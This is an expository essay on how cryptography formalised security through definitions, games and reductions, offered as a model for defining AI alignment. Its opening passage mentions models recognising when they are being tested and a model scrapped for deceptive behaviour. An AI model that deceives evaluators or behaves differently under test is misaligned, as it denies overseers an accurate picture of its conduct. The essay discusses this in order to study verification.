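# Formal security definitions in cryptography as a precedent for making alignment verifiable

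## What a formal security definition contains

A formal security definition states mathematically what it means for a cryptographic scheme, such as a method of encryption, to be secure. It specifies what an attacker may do and what counts as a successful attack. Cryptographers began writing such definitions in 1982. Before then, "secure" was mostly an informal term, and defining it formally let them prove theorems about security. Some researchers now hope to do the same for "aligned" as applied to artificial intelligence.

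Alignment is the property that an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend. It has no agreed formal definition. Engineers can specify before a spacecraft launches which signals will count as a landing, so even a sceptic will accept the result. Developers have no such list for alignment, so they look for signs of trouble instead. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. All of these have gaps; for instance, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, warns that the tools for detecting misaligned models are getting worse. Tests can still give a developer reason to reject a model. OpenAI scrapped the one it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after results showed that it was deceptive, according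 to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. But when a model passes, the developer knows only that those tests found nothing.

Cryptography was once in a similar position. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) describes the field before 1982 as a collection of schemes and attacks, in which people trusted a scheme because clever people had tried to break it and failed. A designer proposed a cipher, others looked for weaknesses, the designer patched whatever they found, and they looked again. Nobody could say when this process had finished. It also wasn't always clear what counted as a break, such as whether a scheme had failed if an attacker could work out one letter of a message or tell that two messages were the same. In *Proofs Probable*, published in Communications of the ACM, RSA co-inventor Ronald Rivest points out that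 security is often a negative property, a claim that somebody else cannot do something. A failed attack is weak evidence that all attacks will fail, including those nobody has thought of.

One important exception was Claude Shannon's 1949 definition of perfect secrecy, but any scheme that achieves it needs a key as long as all the messages it will ever encrypt combined, which rules it out for most purposes. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined a weaker and more practical goal, semantic security (roughly, that an attacker cannot feasibly learn anything about a message from its encrypted form). They also gave a scheme and proved that it meets the definition if a certain mathematical problem is hard. Rogaway cautions that no single paper invented the approach, though he gives theirs the pivotal role.

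### The parts of a definition

A formal security definition starts with syntax, which specifies the type of object it covers. A public-key encryption scheme, for example, consists of three algorithms, one to generate a pair of keys, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. Cryptographers also require correctness, meaning that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original. Correctness covers only honest use, so a scheme that "encrypts" a message by copying it unchanged would meet both requirements without hiding anything.

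The definition describes security in terms of an adversary, which is any algorithm that tries to break the scheme within stated limits on time and access. The definition places no other restrictions on the adversary's method. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) describes the usual arrangement, a security game between the adversary and a second program called the challenger. The challenger runs the scheme and holds its secrets. The adversary sends the challenger requests, receives answers and finally produces an output. A fixed rule then determines whether the adversary has won.

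The permitted requests set the adversary's access, and cryptographers tend to allow a lot. A block cipher such as AES uses a secret key to scramble blocks of data of a fixed length. In the standard game, the adversary may ask for the scrambled version of any block and choose each request based on earlier answers. Its task is to tell the cipher apart from a scrambling rule that the challenger has picked at random. Few real attackers have this much freedom, but Rogaway replies that nobody meant the definition to describe a real attacker. It is useful because ciphers like AES seem to satisfy it and because designers can build simple, provably good schemes from any cipher that does. Weaker definitions that looked more natural had not been of much use to designers.

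The winning rule needs a baseline. Suppose the challenger tosses a coin to decide which of two things to show the adversary, and the adversary must say which it saw. The course handout *Formal Models for Cryptography* points out that an adversary that always gives the same answer wins half the time without having learned anything. Cryptographers therefore measure the adversary's advantage, which is how much better it does than the baseline. The baseline is 1/2 in a guessing game like this one, and 0 or close to it when the adversary has to forge a signature, since a blind guess almost never works.

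In a game like this, the challenger can apply the winning rule mechanically by comparing the adversary's answer with the coin. Such a rule is much harder to find for an AI system. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that for general-purpose systems, no algorithm can define whether an answer is correct or whether it is useful. In their example, a user asks an assistant about the next meeting and is told that it is the one after the current meeting, which is true but unhelpful. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) defines helpful and harmful advice precisely, but only in zero-sum games, where an attacker gains exactly what a defender loses, and most dealings between people are not zero-sum.

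### A worked example: the pseudorandom generator

Programs often need more random bits than they have. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. In the early 1980s, Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, defined what "look random" should mean, and Rogaway uses their definition to show how a vague goal can be made precise.

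A formal security definition starts with the object's syntax. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is any function G that takes a string of n bits to a string of N bits, where N is larger than n. The function that takes every 100-bit seed to a string of 200 zeros is therefore a pseudorandom generator, though a terrible one. Rogaway's rule is always to keep the syntax of an object separate from the measure of its quality, because one cannot say what a thing ought to do before saying what it is.

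The definition measures quality using two games in which an adversary called a distinguisher, D, can request strings and must decide where they come from.

- In Game 1, each time D asks, the challenger picks a fresh random seed s and hands over G(s).
- In Game 0, each time D asks, the challenger picks a random string of N bits and hands that over.

D does not know which game it is in. It outputs 1 if it takes the game to be Game 1, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage against G is

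Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in Game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in Game 0].

A distinguisher that ignores the strings outputs 1 equally often in both games and has advantage 0. One that is always right has advantage 1. (Some texts measure the distance between the probability of winning and 1/2 instead, which gives exactly half this number.)

If the generator always outputs zeros, D can request one string and output 1 if it consists of 200 zeros and 0 otherwise. In Game 1 the string is always 200 zeros, so D outputs 1 with probability 1. In Game 0 the string is 200 random bits, so D outputs 1 with probability 2^−200. The advantage is therefore 1 − 2^−200, which for any practical purpose is 1, and D needs only one request and a trivial amount of computation to achieve it.

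The same test catches less obvious failures. Suppose G writes out its 100-bit seed twice. Each half of the output is perfectly random, so the whole might well look random at a glance, but a distinguisher that checks whether the two halves are equal has advantage 1 − 2^−100. The definition covers every pattern that some algorithm could detect, without listing particular ones such as zeros or repetition. No list of statistical tests, however long, can cover them all.

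If the definition admitted every distinguisher, no generator could meet it. Suppose D requests one string, tries all 2^n possible seeds, and outputs 1 if any of them produces that string. D always outputs 1 in Game 1, but in Game 0 it does so with probability at most 2^(n−N), because G has at most 2^n outputs among the 2^N possible strings. With 100-bit seeds and 200-bit outputs, D's advantage is at least 1 − 2^−100 for any G.

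The idea still works because this distinguisher is far too slow to run in practice. Rosulek (2021), in the textbook *The Joy of Cryptography*, estimates that 2^99 elementary processor steps would cost about $2 quadrillion at Amazon's 2018 cloud prices, roughly the value of all human economic activity since 300,000 BC. Trying 2^100 seeds would cost at least twice that. In 1955, the mathematician John Nash wrote to the US National Security Agency that a cipher could be safe in practice if breaking it, though possible in principle, took long enough. The agency kept his letters classified until 2012. A definition should therefore require only that every reasonable distinguisher have an insignificant advantage. Cryptographers handle the words "reasonable" and "insignificant" in two ways.

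### Asymptotic and concrete security

The older approach, asymptotic security, is based on how attacks scale. It introduces a security parameter n, which the user can increase to make the scheme harder to break. For a generator, n can be the length of the seed. The syntax changes slightly because G must now accept seeds of every length. "Reasonable" then means polynomial time, so for some constant c the adversary takes at most about n^c steps. "Insignificant" means negligible, or smaller than the inverse of every polynomial once n is large enough. In symbols, a function ε(n) is negligible if for every c > 0 there is a K such that ε(n) < n^−c for all n ≥ K. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n^5 is not, because it shrinks towards zero more slowly than 1/n^6. A generator is secure if every polynomial-time distinguisher has negligible advantage.

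These two notions fit together well. If an attack succeeds with negligible probability, an adversary might repeat it n times, or n^3 times. The repeated attack still runs in polynomial time, but its chance of success is at most a polynomial times a negligible number, which is still negligible.

However, the definition does not establish that any particular key length is secure. An algorithm that takes n^1000 steps runs in polynomial time, but it would never finish on an input of interesting size. The definition also requires security only "once n is large enough", which might mean 100 or 100 million. A scheme that anyone could break at every key length below a million bits would count as secure if nobody could break it at longer ones. The definition does not apply to a cipher with a fixed key length, such as AES, because with no n to grow, every attack takes constant time, including brute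 force. Users therefore need other evidence to choose a key length.

Concrete security, which Rogaway and Mihir Bellare popularised, states a scheme's security in specific numbers. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no adversary that runs for at most t steps has an advantage greater than ε. In an example from the lecture notes *Relaxing Security*, an adversary that had performed 2^60 operations every second since the big bang would have an advantage of less than one in a trillion against a (2^120, 2^−40)-secure encryption scheme. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) describes the corresponding measure of insecurity, the highest success probability of any attack within a given resource limit. This measure counts every attack that exists mathematically, even one that nobody has a feasible way of finding, so it can make a cipher look weaker than it is in practice. The number of steps also depends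 on the machine.

With this approach, the definition gives a number for the adversary's advantage, and users decide whether it is low enough to call the scheme secure. Rogaway thinks this division of labour is right. The decision can depend on facts outside the definition, such as how many keys are in use. An advantage of 2^−40 is about one in a trillion, which most people would accept for a single key. If a company issues a billion keys and an adversary has that chance against each of them, the probability that at least one is broken may be as high as one in a thousand.

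Rogaway thinks the two approaches differ little in one respect, because a practised reader can usually extract a concrete proof from an asymptotic one. But he thinks the choice between them mattered a great deal to the field. The early definitions were all asymptotic and suited theorists, who built elaborate and slow schemes. Practitioners found the language alien, and for years the two groups went to separate conferences.

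A recent attack by Anthropic on HAWK, a digital signature scheme under evaluation for a future standard, shows how much asymptotic and concrete assessments of security can differ. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* explains that the attack still takes exponential time, so it changes little asymptotically. But it roughly halves the scheme's bits of security, where n bits means that the best known attack needs 2^n steps. Halving 128 bits would leave 64, which is within reach of an attacker. In 2017 researchers broke the hash function SHA-1 with about 2^63 evaluations, a computation that would have cost between $110,000 and $560,000 on Amazon's machines. Doubling HAWK's key sizes could in theory restore the margin, but it would also make the scheme slower and bulkier, and efficiency was the reason for having HAWK.

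## How "the ciphertext reveals nothing" became a definition

People encrypt a message so that an eavesdropper who intercepts the encrypted version, the ciphertext, will learn nothing from it. The textbook chapter *Cryptography* points out that a scheme could prevent anyone from recovering the key or the whole message and still reveal the message's first ten bits, which may be all the eavesdropper wanted.

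### Perfect secrecy

In 1949 Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, started from what the eavesdropper believes before she intercepts anything. She may already think some messages more likely than others. A scheme has perfect secrecy if the ciphertext never changes those probabilities:

Pr[the message is m, given that the ciphertext is c] = Pr[the message is m], for every m and c.

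This is the same as requiring that every message have an equal chance of producing any given ciphertext. Shannon's smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and a key with two equally likely values. With one key the sender writes 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no", and with the other key does the reverse. An eavesdropper who sees a 0 cannot tell which key produced it. If she was 90% sure beforehand that the answer would be "yes", she is still 90% sure.

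The one-time pad extends this to messages of any length. The key is a string of random bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each message bit wherever the key has a 1. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Under any one key, different messages must give different ciphertexts, or the recipient could not decrypt them, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. Perfect secrecy requires that each message be able to produce all of those ciphertexts, and a message needs a different key to produce each one. A message of n bits therefore needs a key of at least n bits.

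The sender also needs a fresh key for every message. The Soviet Union was using one-time pads before the 1940s, but making enough keys was so hard that it began to reuse them. Analysts on the US Army's Venona project noticed the reuse in October 1943, and over 37 years the project exposed hundreds of Soviet agents.

Shannon's definition gives the eavesdropper unlimited time, so no public-key scheme can meet it, however long its keys. Reyzin points out in *Encryption* that the public key and the ciphertext together determine the message. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message in every possible way until one matched the ciphertext. Because the information is there, a definition of security for public-key encryption can require only that no feasible computation can make use of it.

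### Why public-key encryption has to be random

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed that each user publish a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keep the decryption key private. They wanted to build this from a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert without some secret information. RSA, the best-known example, is deterministic in its original form, so the same message always gives the same ciphertext.

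Suppose an eavesdropper knows that the message is either "yes" or "no". She can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext she intercepted, so she learns the message without inverting the encryption function. The attack works on any set of messages small enough to try one by one, such as the numbers from 0 to 10, an example given in Sloan's *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986).

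Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, the journal version of their 1982 work, raised two more general objections. A function that is hard to invert on random numbers might be easy to invert on English sentences, which are far from random. It might also leak part of the message. They wanted to let people play cards over the telephone, where revealing even the colour of a card would spoil the game. Richard Lipton had found that an earlier protocol for this leaked one bit about the hidden cards. Every deterministic scheme leaks something. For instance, anyone can see whether the ciphertext is an even number, which is a fact about the message because the message determines the ciphertext.

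Goldwasser and Micali showed that hiding a secret bit inside a large random number and encrypting the number can fail too. For example, the encryption might send x to the remainder of g^x on division by p, where p is a large prime and g is a suitable number. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover x in general, but its last bit is easy to find. With p = 7 and g = 3, even values of x give remainders 2, 4 and 1, and odd values give 3, 6 and 5. The remainders 1, 2 and 4 are exactly the nonzero squares modulo 7. There is a fast test for squares modulo a prime, so an eavesdropper could read a secret hidden in the last bit of x.

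They solved this by making encryption random. The sender uses random bits to encrypt, so each message has a great many possible ciphertexts, and an eavesdropper who encrypts "yes" herself will almost certainly get a different ciphertext from the sender's. Rivest told Communications of the ACM that the need for randomness surprised many people.

### Semantic security and indistinguishability

Semantic security is Shannon's idea restricted to feasible adversaries. Let f be any fact about the message that an adversary might want, such as the suit of a playing card. The adversary can guess before it sees a ciphertext. If all 52 cards are equally likely, it will name the right suit a quarter of the time, and no strategy does better. In general the best it can do is to guess the most likely value of f. Write p_f for the probability that this guess is right. A scheme is semantically secure if, for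 every feasible adversary A, every f and every way of choosing the message m,

Pr[A(pk, c) = f(m)] ≤ p_f + ε(n),

where pk is the public key, c is an encryption of m, n is the security parameter and ε is negligible. An adversary that used the ciphertext to name the suit 30% of the time would break the scheme, although it would usually be wrong. The definition allows any f at all, including functions that no algorithm can compute.

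Reyzin gives a more recent version that also covers what the adversary knows from other sources. It compares A with a second algorithm, B, which never sees the ciphertext or the public key. Both receive the length of the message, |m|, and some background information about it, h(m). For every A there must be a B such that, whatever f, h and the distribution of messages,

Pr[A(pk, c, |m|, h(m)) = f(m)] − Pr[B(|m|, h(m)) = f(m)] ≤ ε(n).

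B receives the message's length because encryption cannot hide it. "Yes" has three letters and "no" has two, so a sender who wants to conceal the answer must pad both words to the same length before encrypting.

Goldwasser and Micali's other definition, which they called polynomial security, is now usually known as indistinguishability. In today's terms it is a game:

1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
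2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m0 and m1.
3. The challenger tosses a coin to pick b, which is 0 or 1, and gives the adversary an encryption of m_b.
4. The adversary outputs a guess, b′.

The scheme is secure if every feasible adversary has

Pr[b′ = b] ≤ 1/2 + ε(n).

The adversary picks both messages and has the public key. If the scheme is deterministic, the adversary can encrypt m0 itself, compare the result with the ciphertext it was given, and win every time, so no deterministic public-key scheme can meet this definition.

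### Why the two definitions are equivalent

A scheme that meets the game's definition of security is also semantically secure, and vice versa, even though the game involves only two messages and one bit while semantic security covers every fact about every kind of message.

Semantic security implies indistinguishability. Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of m0 from encryptions of m1. Consider a sender who sends only those two messages, each half the time, and let f indicate which one was sent. Without the ciphertext, nobody can guess f correctly more than half the time. With the ciphertext, the adversary can, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

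*GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a short argument for the converse. Suppose A can compute f(m) from a ciphertext with probability p_f + δ, where δ is not negligible. A second attacker, B, can then use A to play the game. B draws m0 and m1 independently from the same distribution and sends them to the challenger. It runs A on the ciphertext it gets back and compares the answer with f(m0) and f(m1). If the answer matches exactly one of them, B guesses that message. Otherwise, B guesses at random.

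A's answer matches the message inside the ciphertext with probability p_f + δ. It matches the other message with probability at most p_f, because A has seen nothing that depends on that message. The guess is therefore right with probability

1/2 + 1/2 (Pr[A's answer matches the encrypted message] − Pr[it matches the other]) ≥ 1/2 + δ/2.

For example, if A correctly names the suit of an encrypted card 30% of the time, this strategy wins the game 52.5% of the time. That figure is an average over pairs of cards, so the strategy wins at least that often for at least one pair.

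This argument works only if the strategy can check A's answer against f(m0) and f(m1). Dodis and Ruhl therefore limit semantic security to facts that an efficient algorithm can verify, and argue that an adversary gains little from a guess it cannot check. Goldwasser and Micali's original proof does not need this limit. They showed that if A beats guessing, its answers must be distributed differently for some messages than for others. The strategy can detect this difference without computing f, by running A repeatedly on encryptions it makes itself. The resulting bound is weaker, because an advantage of δ in computing f becomes an advantage of roughly δ² in the game instead of δ/2.

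Naor and Yung, in *Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks*, write that semantic security expresses what people want from encryption, but that indistinguishability is easier to prove. A direct proof of semantic security has to deal with every function f of the message and every distribution of messages. In the indistinguishability game, the adversary wins by guessing a single bit, so a proof need only show that no feasible adversary can do this noticeably better than chance. Reyzin notes that semantic security can be much more powerful in proofs about larger protocols that use encryption, because it rules out learning any fact about the message. Because the two definitions are equivalent, a cryptographer can prove indistinguishability and then rely on semantic security.

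### Agreement among definitions as evidence

Andrew Yao proposed a third definition, based on data compression. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a series of messages in as few bits as possible, and Bob already has their encryptions. If the ciphertexts leaked anything useful, Alice could send fewer bits. Under Yao's definition, a scheme is secure if having the ciphertexts saves her only a negligible amount. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, proved that all three definitions are equivalent, and took this as evidence that cryptographers had found the right notion of security.

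The agreement between the definitions is good evidence, but Sloan's thesis, which includes joint work with Micali, shows that they were not equivalent as first published and had to be adjusted. Goldwasser and Micali had given the key-generating program the list of messages the user might send and the probability of each. Sloan describes a scheme that exploits this. When all n-bit messages are equally likely, it encrypts every message properly except all zeros and all ones, which it sends unencrypted. An adversary that chooses those two messages wins the indistinguishability game every time. Yet a random message is one of them with probability only 2/2^n, so the scheme is still semantically secure.

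Sloan fixed this by giving the key generator no information about the messages, so that one scheme must be secure for every distribution. He prefers this version partly because it makes the definitions equivalent, which is somewhat circular if the equivalence is then used as evidence for them. His other, stronger reason is that cryptographers normally tried to design schemes that were secure for all kinds of messages anyway, and Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme already was.

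Definitions of secrecy do not automatically agree. In *Towards Foundations of Cryptography*, Jürgensen and Robbins compared several natural definitions of perfect secrecy, drawn from fields such as probability theory and computational complexity, and concluded that none fully matches the intuitive idea. Some accept a system with weak keys, and others cannot be used to prove the secrecy of a system that seems perfectly secret. It is therefore informative that three quite different definitions of computational secrecy could be made to coincide with small changes.

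But all three definitions assume the same adversary, a passive eavesdropper who sees ciphertexts and computes. Their agreement is evidence that they express "learns nothing" well, but it has no bearing on whether real adversaries are passive. If several independent definitions of alignment turned out to be equivalent, that would be encouraging in the same way, but they could still all omit the same danger.

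### The Goldwasser–Micali scheme

The scheme that Goldwasser and Micali built to meet their definition encrypts one bit at a time and relies on the difference between numbers that are squares modulo n and numbers that are not. The recipient chooses two large primes, multiplies them to get n, and keeps the primes secret. The public key consists of n and a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with n, and then computes

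- r² mod n to encrypt a 0,
- y·r² mod n to encrypt a 1.

In a small example, n = 77 = 7 × 11 and y = 6. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and the squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, so 6 is not a square modulo either. To encrypt the bit 1 with r = 2, the sender computes 6 × 4 = 24. With r = 3, the same bit becomes 6 × 9 = 54. The recipient divides the ciphertext by 7 and by 11. If both remainders are squares, the bit is 0, and if neither is, the bit is 1.

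| Ciphertext | Remainder modulo 7 | Remainder modulo 11 | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3, not a square | 2, not a square | 1 |
| 54 | 5, not a square | 10, not a square | 1 |
| 4 | 4, a square | 4, a square | 0 |

(The 1984 paper prints the decryption rule the wrong way round. Anyone who followed it literally would read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.)

The choice of y matters because anyone can quickly compute a number's Jacobi symbol without knowing the primes. The symbol is +1 if the number is a square modulo both primes or modulo neither, and −1 if it is a square modulo just one. If the recipient had chosen y = 3, which is a square modulo 11 but not modulo 7, every encryption of 1 would have symbol −1 and every encryption of 0 would have +1, so an eavesdropper could read the message. With y = 6, every encryption has symbol +1. Thirty numbers below 77 that share no factor with it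 have this symbol. Fifteen are squares and encrypt 0, and the other fifteen encrypt 1.

The number 77 is easy to factor, but when n is large enough, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two halves apart without knowing its prime factors. Carl Friedrich Gauss discussed this problem in 1801, and Goldwasser and Micali's security proof assumes it is hard. Their scheme is very wasteful because it encrypts each bit of the message as a number about as long as n. Blum and Goldwasser later designed a randomized scheme that compares well with RSA in speed and ciphertext length.

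### Adversaries who can have ciphertexts decrypted

Suppose an adversary intercepts the ciphertext 24. It cannot tell whether 24 is a square, but it can multiply by the public number 6:

24 × 6 = 144, which is 67 modulo 77.

The recipient would find that 67 leaves a remainder of 4 modulo 7 and 1 modulo 11. Both are squares, so 67 decrypts to 0. The adversary has flipped the hidden bit without knowing what it was. This works for every ciphertext, because multiplying by y turns y·r² into (y·r)² and r² into y·r².

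Flipping the bit tells the adversary nothing by itself, but if the adversary can persuade the recipient to decrypt 67 and reveal the answer, 0, it learns that 24 encrypted 1. Refusing to decrypt 24 therefore doesn't protect the secret. Refusing flipped versions of 24 as well would not be enough, because the adversary could instead multiply 24 by the square 4 to get 19, a new encryption of the same bit.

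None of this contradicts Goldwasser and Micali's theorem, which covers only an adversary that eavesdrops. They said so in the paper and noted that other attacks were possible. Cryptographers now classify attacks by the adversary's access. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary can have messages of its choice encrypted. The game above already allows this, because in public-key encryption every adversary has the public key. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the adversary can also have ciphertexts decrypted.

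Naor and Yung defined one version of this attack, in which the adversary can use the decryption machine only before it receives the ciphertext it has to break. Cryptographers nicknamed it the lunch-break attack, after an intruder who uses the machine while everyone else is out. Naor and Yung also built the first public-key scheme with a proof of security against it. The sender encrypts each message under two keys and attaches a proof that reveals only that both ciphertexts contain the same message. The recipient decrypts only if the proof is valid. Such protection was needed because Blum and Goldwasser's more efficient scheme, though secure against eavesdroppers, provably fails under chosen-ciphertext attack.

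The trick with 67 isn't possible in a lunchtime attack, because the adversary must ask for a decryption after it has seen 24. Rackoff and Simon's *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof of Knowledge and Chosen Ciphertext Attack* gives a definition that covers this case. The game is the same as before, except that the adversary may have any ciphertext other than the challenge decrypted, both before and after it receives the challenge. If it could have the challenge itself decrypted, no scheme would be secure. An adversary can always win this game against the Goldwasser–Micali scheme.

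An adversary that can decrypt everything except the one ciphertext it cares about has a close parallel in practice, though it may seem as unrealistic as the one in the block-cipher game. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) point out in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* that much the same situation arises when two computers use encryption to agree on a temporary key. Reyzin describes how, in 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher published a reasonably practical chosen-ciphertext attack on the most common way of using RSA, which some people had believed was secure against such attacks.

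Bellare and colleagues also related the definitions to non-malleability, which requires that an adversary cannot turn a ciphertext into an encryption of a related message, as in the step from 24 to 67. They proved that any scheme secure under Rackoff and Simon's definition is non-malleable. Security against lunch-break attacks does not guarantee non-malleability, because if any scheme has that security, then some scheme has it and is still malleable. They therefore recommended using "chosen-ciphertext attack" to mean the stronger version.

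Cryptographers had adopted indistinguishability for chosen-ciphertext attacks without first proving it equivalent to semantic security, the result that justified it for eavesdroppers. Bellare and colleagues remarked that nobody seemed even to have defined semantic security under these attacks. They expected the equivalence to hold again, but had not yet checked.

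## What a security proof establishes and what it assumes

Most security proofs in cryptography are conditional. They show that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem, which cryptographers assume is hard. They do this with a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution of the problem.

### A reduction step by step

The Goldwasser–Micali scheme, which encrypts 0 as r² and 1 as y·r² modulo n, has a short security reduction. *Goldwasser–Micali Encryption Scheme* (Pan, 2021) states the theorem in its modern form, that the scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attack if the quadratic residuosity problem is hard. The problem is to decide whether a number with Jacobi symbol +1 is a square modulo n without knowing the prime factors of n, and a random guess is right half the time.

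Suppose an adversary A wins the indistinguishability game with probability 1/2 + ε. An algorithm D can use A to recognise squares:

1. D receives n and z.
2. D gives A the public key (n, z), as if z were a properly chosen y.
3. A chooses its two messages, which are 0 and 1, since the scheme encrypts single bits.
4. D tosses a coin to pick b and chooses a random r. It sends A the ciphertext r² if b is 0, or z·r² if b is 1.
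5. A guesses b. If the guess is right, D answers "not a square". If it is wrong, D answers "square".

When z is not a square, the key is valid and A is playing the real game, so it guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε. When z is a square, r² and z·r² are both random squares, so the ciphertext carries no information about b. With n = 77 and z = 4, for instance, the ciphertext 16 could be an encryption of 0 with r = 4 or of 1 with r = 2. A then guesses correctly with probability 1/2, whatever its method. D therefore answers "not a square" with probability 1/2 + ε when that is true and 1/2 when it is false, which gives it an advantage of ε, and it runs for barely longer than A.

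Repetition makes D reliable. Suppose A wins 60% of the time for a particular n. D can multiply z by a fresh random square, which gives a square exactly when z is one, and run the procedure again. In 1,000 runs, A will be right about 600 times if z is not a square and about 500 times if it is. If D answers "not a square" when A is right more than 550 times, and "square" otherwise, it will be wrong roughly once in a thousand cases.

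D never looks at how A works, so the argument covers every feasible adversary.

### What follows from the proof

The theorem establishes only that if no feasible algorithm recognises squares noticeably better than chance, then no feasible eavesdropper learns anything about the message. It does not establish that the scheme is secure, because nobody has proved that recognising squares is hard. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. If P were equal to NP, factoring would be easy, and anyone who can factor n can recognise squares. Breaking the scheme may also be easier than factoring, since there may be a way to recognise squares without finding the primes. The theorem does not cover an adversary who can have ciphertexts decrypted.

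The assumption is also very close to the conclusion. An encryption of 0 is a random square and an encryption of 1 is a random non-square, so assuming that nobody can recognise squares is nearly the same as assuming that nobody can read the ciphertexts. This raises the question of why cryptographers don't simply assume that their schemes are secure.

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, argues that people can judge some assumptions much better than others. His main example is the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This seems impossible for hard problems, and when the definition first appeared, researchers wondered whether any such proofs existed. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The existence of one-way functions is much easier to believe, because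 everyone is familiar with processes that seem hard to reverse. Goldreich knows of no other reason to believe that zero-knowledge proofs exist for hard problems.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, propose that an assumption should be independent of the scheme that relies on it. Quadratic residuosity meets this standard because mathematicians studied it long before cryptographers used it, but many newer assumptions do not. Goldwasser and Kalai warn that the field might end up assuming that "the scheme itself is secure", which would make a proof meaningless. A proof of alignment could have the same flaw. For example, a theorem that some training method produces aligned models, provided that the models never learn to deceive their trainers, would assume most of what it was supposed to prove.

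### How much security the reduction preserves

A reduction turns an attack on a scheme that takes time T and succeeds with probability ε into a solution to the underlying problem that takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) calls the ratio T′ε/(Tε′) the tightness gap. If the gap is close to 1, breaking the scheme is about as hard as solving the problem, but if it is 2^40, breaking the scheme might be 2^40 times easier.

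Large gaps often come from the number of messages. Suppose a proof covers one ciphertext, but the adversary sees 2^40 of them, about a trillion, and has to tell whether they encrypt one list of messages or another. The usual argument changes the first list into the second one message at a time, which produces a chain of 2^40 steps. If the adversary has advantage δ between the two ends of the chain, its average advantage over a single step is δ/2^40. But each step changes only one ciphertext. If nobody can break one ciphertext with advantage greater than 2^−80, then δ/2^40 is at most 2^−80, so

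δ ≤ 2^40 × 2^−80 = 2^−40.

The designer's bound has weakened from one in a trillion trillion for each ciphertext to one in a trillion for the whole collection. To guarantee 2^−80 for the collection, each ciphertext would need a bound of 2^−120, which usually means longer keys and a slower scheme. Goldwasser–Micali avoids this loss because, if z is a square, every ciphertext made with it is a random square, however many there are. D therefore works as well for a trillion bits as for one.

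A loose reduction gives an upper limit on what an adversary can achieve, but the true figure may be far lower, so looseness alone does not show that an attack exists. Koblitz and Menezes argue that designers should assume the worst until somebody finds a tighter proof, because the gap sometimes corresponds to a real attack. They cite several encryption schemes with single-user security proofs where an attacker can compromise one of n users n times faster than the best known attack compromises a given user. They also cite MQDSS, a signature scheme whose designers had an asymptotic proof and chose parameters meant to give 128 bits of security. In 2019 Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge an MQDSS signature in 2^95 operations. Their attack does not contradict the asymptotic proof because it takes exponential time.

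At practical sizes, a gap can leave no guarantee at all. Designers of lattice-based encryption, a leading candidate to resist quantum computers, often cite a theorem that links it to the hardest cases of a lattice problem. For one reasonable choice of parameters, the gap in that theorem is 2^504. Even an instant attack on the encryption would then give only an algorithm that solves the lattice problem in about 2^504 steps, and an algorithm that slow would not undermine anyone's confidence in lattices. In another case, people took an asymptotic theorem about a pseudorandom generator to mean that they could safely extract 9 bits per step with a 768-bit modulus. Koblitz and Menezes put those numbers into one of the best concrete bounds and found that it guaranteed nothing, because it covered only adversaries whose running time was less than a large negative number.

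### How each part of a proof can fail

Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) that the theorem-proof style of mathematics was of limited relevance to cryptography and often produced misleading papers. Their 2019 review divides provable security into four components, any of which can fail: the description of the protocol, the definitions, the assumptions and the proof.

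The description may leave out a check that the real system needs. Hugo Krawczyk designed HMQV, a method for agreeing on a key, as a variant of the older MQV that would have a security proof. He dropped a step that validates public keys because his proof seemed to work without it. MQV's designers had included that step to stop a known attack. Krawczyk's proof turned out to contain errors, and some versions of HMQV were vulnerable to the same attack. The definitions may also be too weak. For example, the standard definition of a secure signature allows someone to claim another person's signature as their own.

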